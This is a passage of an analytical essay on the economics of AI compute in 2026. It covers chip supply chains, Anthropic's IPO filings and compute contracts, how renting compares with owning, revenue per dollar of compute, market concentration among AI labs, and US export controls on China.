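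Dependence on particular manufacturers is harder to avoid. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan for its processors and on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea for memory. TSMC also makes AMD's and Google's AI chips, so a lab that leaves Nvidia usually still depends on TSMC. Capri thinks Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to exploit their position, because they want to keep their earnings. The more ordinary risk is that factory output is limited and goes to whoever ordered first.

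Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle buy the finished chips, install them in data centers and rent them out. The data centers need electricity, which requires permits and grid connections. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for every grid upgrade its data centers need. The Financial Times reported that it also agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not confirm this (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

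Governments can also act against a lab directly. In February 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Two courts have since issued opposing rulings in separate cases.

### Owners and renters

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly everything they used. Meta also rents compute, and Epoch AI notes that it signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. Google has the world's largest stock of AI chips and rents some of it to its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic.

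Renting compute lets a lab grow without first paying for the hardware. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. It had used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money to reach sales of about $46 billion a year. A lab that owned its hardware would have had to spend far more before serving its first customer.

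The drawback is dependence, which Anthropic has begun to reduce. In a program called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and data center operations, while Anthropic obtains its own chips from suppliers such as Broadcom. Others borrow much of the money. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), a company set up for the purpose raises debt, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October.

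An owner can also earn a great deal from chips without having the best model. SpaceXAI came last of the five American labs in mid-2026, but its agreements with Anthropic have grown from the lease of one data center to deals worth as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Rent of that size can pay for the next data center, so in this case control of infrastructure does bring more infrastructure, but it has not put SpaceXAI's models in front.

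### Whether revenue or compute came first

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced the multi-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it attributed to growth in its customer base. Broadcom told its investors that Anthropic's use of the new capacity "is dependent on Anthropic’s continued commercial success", in a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. The order of events fits the view that revenue brought compute.

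But Anthropic needed chips to earn that revenue, and it had ordered them 12 to 18 months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) cites the company's explanation that its compute did not change with demand in the same period. When demand jumped, Anthropic earned more from the same chips. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent four times as much on compute as a year earlier and took in nearly 15 times the revenue. If revenue had grown only as fast as the spending, it would have been about $3.2 billion instead of $11.6 billion. Most of the difference came from better products, above all its coding tool, and from selling capacity it had already paid for.

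By then Anthropic was short of chips and had been rationing access to Claude. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". The day it leased Colossus 1 in May, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers. In this case more compute did bring in revenue, because customers were already waiting for it.

The following quarter shows what the additional capacity was worth. The first three columns come from Anthropic's filings and press coverage of them, and the last two are calculated from those figures.

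| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Spending on compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Extra revenue per extra dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.10 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 | $1.25 |

Lucas Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic needs to prove that each additional dollar of compute generates more value than the one before. Anthropic could stay profitable without meeting that standard, but a compounding lead requires something close to it. Anthropic fell short of Walter's standard in the third quarter.

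Two things besides weaker demand pulled the figure down. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, and that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. The last column is also a rough measure of the return on chips because customers use a minority of them. In the first half of the year, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude, which may bring in revenue later.

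OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic but got less revenue from it. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, and its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or about 80 cents per dollar of planned compute spending. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), its operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, since Anthropic records the full price the customer pays and OpenAI records only its own share of some sales. Correcting for this can't close the gap, because partner fees, sales and marketing together take about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and subtracting all of that would still leave more than $13 billion.

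The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI widened in the autumn. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stayed at about $50 billion through November and that its quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections. Yet OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, 15 times its annualized revenue. *Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* reports that Oracle's shares fell 9% on the news of the shortfall, while Meta's hardly moved. Oracle has a large part of OpenAI's orders on its books, so it is exposed when OpenAI misses its forecasts.

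Investors still have to cover the gap between what AI developers spend and what they earn. OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of the investors are also suppliers. When Anthropic set the price range for its public offering in November, Broadcom, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares in a separate sale. Critics call such deals circular because Anthropic will spend much of the money on the same companies' chips and data centers. The money still buys real chips, but for a while it can come from optimistic suppliers rather than from customers.

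### What scarcity does to prices and contracts

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the 30% rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. At the higher price, a lab gets 23% fewer chips for the same money. A lab with a contract at the old price still gets the full number, so buying early gives it an advantage. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filing that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

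The advantage is worth a fixed percentage, however, unless prices go on rising, and it ends when the contract does. It also has a cost. Predicting demand years ahead is difficult, and Dario Amodei has said that if Anthropic bought compute for tenfold annual growth and grew only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. Much of the compute it has now ordered can't be sent back. Tom's Hardware listed the contracts in the October filing:

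| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Several TPU providers | TPUs, from 2028 | $125–150 billion | Terms not disclosed |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
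| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

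Roughly $495 billion of this is in contracts that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier fails in some way. The SpaceXAI chips are the easiest to give up, but they are among those Anthropic is using now to relieve the shortage. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) predicts that the move toward buying chips directly will absorb much of the cash Anthropic would otherwise generate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, and could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. The payments are spread over time, though, and the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is less than Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

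Whether OpenAI, the larger lab, is taking the larger share of new capacity depends on which years are counted. By November, Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, more than OpenAI's $750 billion. But Anthropic's commitments extend to 2045, and only $451.6 billion falls before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed about 1.7 times as much as Anthropic up to then, whereas its capacity at the end of 2025 was a little under 1.4 times Anthropic's. That would fit a lead that compounds, provided OpenAI can pay.

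Other counts give different ratios. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small site that adds up signed contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Anthropic's own total omits $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under deals without a fixed price, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes. Anthropic accounts for most of the reported growth in commitments since September, but part of that growth comes from a change in what the totals include, so it is only weak evidence that the smaller lab is catching up.

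High prices have also drawn in other suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of capacity from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. This capacity, which runs on AMD chips rather than Nvidia's, equals about a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, have also looked into designing their own chips. Most of these alternatives are slow to arrive. Anthropic will not get the first capacity under its supply agreement with AMD, or most of its new TPUs, until 2027 or later, so a lab that ran short in 2026 had to pay the market price or limit how much its customers could use.

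### Landlords who compete with their tenants

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers, and build or sell models that compete with Claude. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces.

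Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its ties to cloud companies could "adversely affect our access to compute". Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) explains that these companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has withheld compute.

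Google currently has good reason to keep supplying Anthropic, which it partly owns and which owes it at least $114.5 billion by 2033. That could change if chips became worth more inside Google's lab than outside it, for example because each one could run automated researchers that improve Gemini. Google might then stop offering new capacity to its rivals. Labs that rent month by month would be the most exposed, since a long contract binds the supplier as well as the customer. This risk may be the best argument for controlling infrastructure, because ownership matters little as long as suppliers are willing to rent.

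### Fixed costs and the number of firms

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among AI developers, but say the fixed cost of training creates economies of scale that may concentrate the market over time. They worry that the market might tip toward one firm, and that companies that control chips or clouds might extend their power into models, or model developers might extend theirs into chips or clouds.

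Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how strong the effect of fixed costs can be. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers and at least another 36 cents on training, research and internal use. A rival that spent the same amount on research but earned half as much would spend 73 cents of every dollar on it. If serving costs took the same share of its revenue, it would have 12 cents left, against Anthropic's 49. If both then spent 19 cents on marketing and partners, as Anthropic does, the rival would lose money. To survive, it would have to do less research, raise money from investors, or copy its competitors.

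The market for AI models sold to businesses through programming interfaces is already concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending in this market and OpenAI 31%. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The total for these two firms alone is nearly 4,000, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

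Even in a concentrated market, the leader can lose its position. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026 with fewer chips. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and can leave. Some technology companies have been pushing their staff to use the companies' own tools, and daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rose tenfold between early August and late October. Prices have also been falling, and Anthropic says it cut the cost of a task by about 40% between two versions of its Opus model released in 2026.

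Customers can switch models fairly easily, which keeps the ranking of labs unstable. The number of contenders stays small because a new lab, even if it rents its chips, needs tens of billions of dollars to do enough research to matter. Second Thoughts describes early success attracting money, customers and staff. That fits this market better than an account in which the largest owner of chips gradually takes everything, since Google owns the most chips and is not well ahead.

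### Export controls

A government, by contrast, can control infrastructure without outbidding anyone. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers now need a license to supply these chips, high-bandwidth memory and some chipmaking machines. The November 2026 rule on remote access extended these restrictions to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies.

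The controls have leaked, and after four years foreign designs probably still provide nearly four fifths of China's AI compute. The Institute for Progress credits China with 4.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips account for only about a million of these. Chips rented abroad account for another million and smuggled ones for perhaps 900,000. Chinese companies presumably bought the remaining 1.7 million or so legally, either before a rule covered them or under a license. These estimates come from different sources and may not fit together exactly.

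It is harder to say how much more computing power China would have without the controls. Smaller Chinese labs have too little revenue to buy chips on an American scale, even without controls. The controls most constrain Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have the money. Anthropic turned revenue into chips in a few weeks in the spring of 2026, but these companies have to get a license, smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

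A ban on selling chips to China gives the country that imposes it little extra compute. When memory supply limits chip production, the chips China can't buy go to other customers. If China would otherwise have taken a tenth of the world's supply, everyone else gets 11% more. At the current pace of progress, that moves an American lab ahead by about two weeks. The ban also adds a few months to China's lag, which accounts for nearly all of its effect on the race. It has a larger effect on how many AI systems China can run once it has trained them.

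Capri thinks American control goes well beyond chips. American technology companies own about 70% of the usable capacity in undersea cables, and American law can require their cloud divisions to hand over data stored abroad. In 2020, American regulators blocked the Hong Kong section of a cable backed by Google and Meta, and the companies abandoned about 13,000 kilometers of cable already on the sea floor. This supports Capri's claim that Washington has this power, but American companies bore the loss. Capri also thinks China may build a separate system with its own cables, standards and rules.

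The controls could speed that up. Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, and their orders help pay for its next generation of chips, much as Anthropic's sales pay for its next data center. For the next few years, though, the shortage of memory will probably hold Huawei back more than the extra orders help it.
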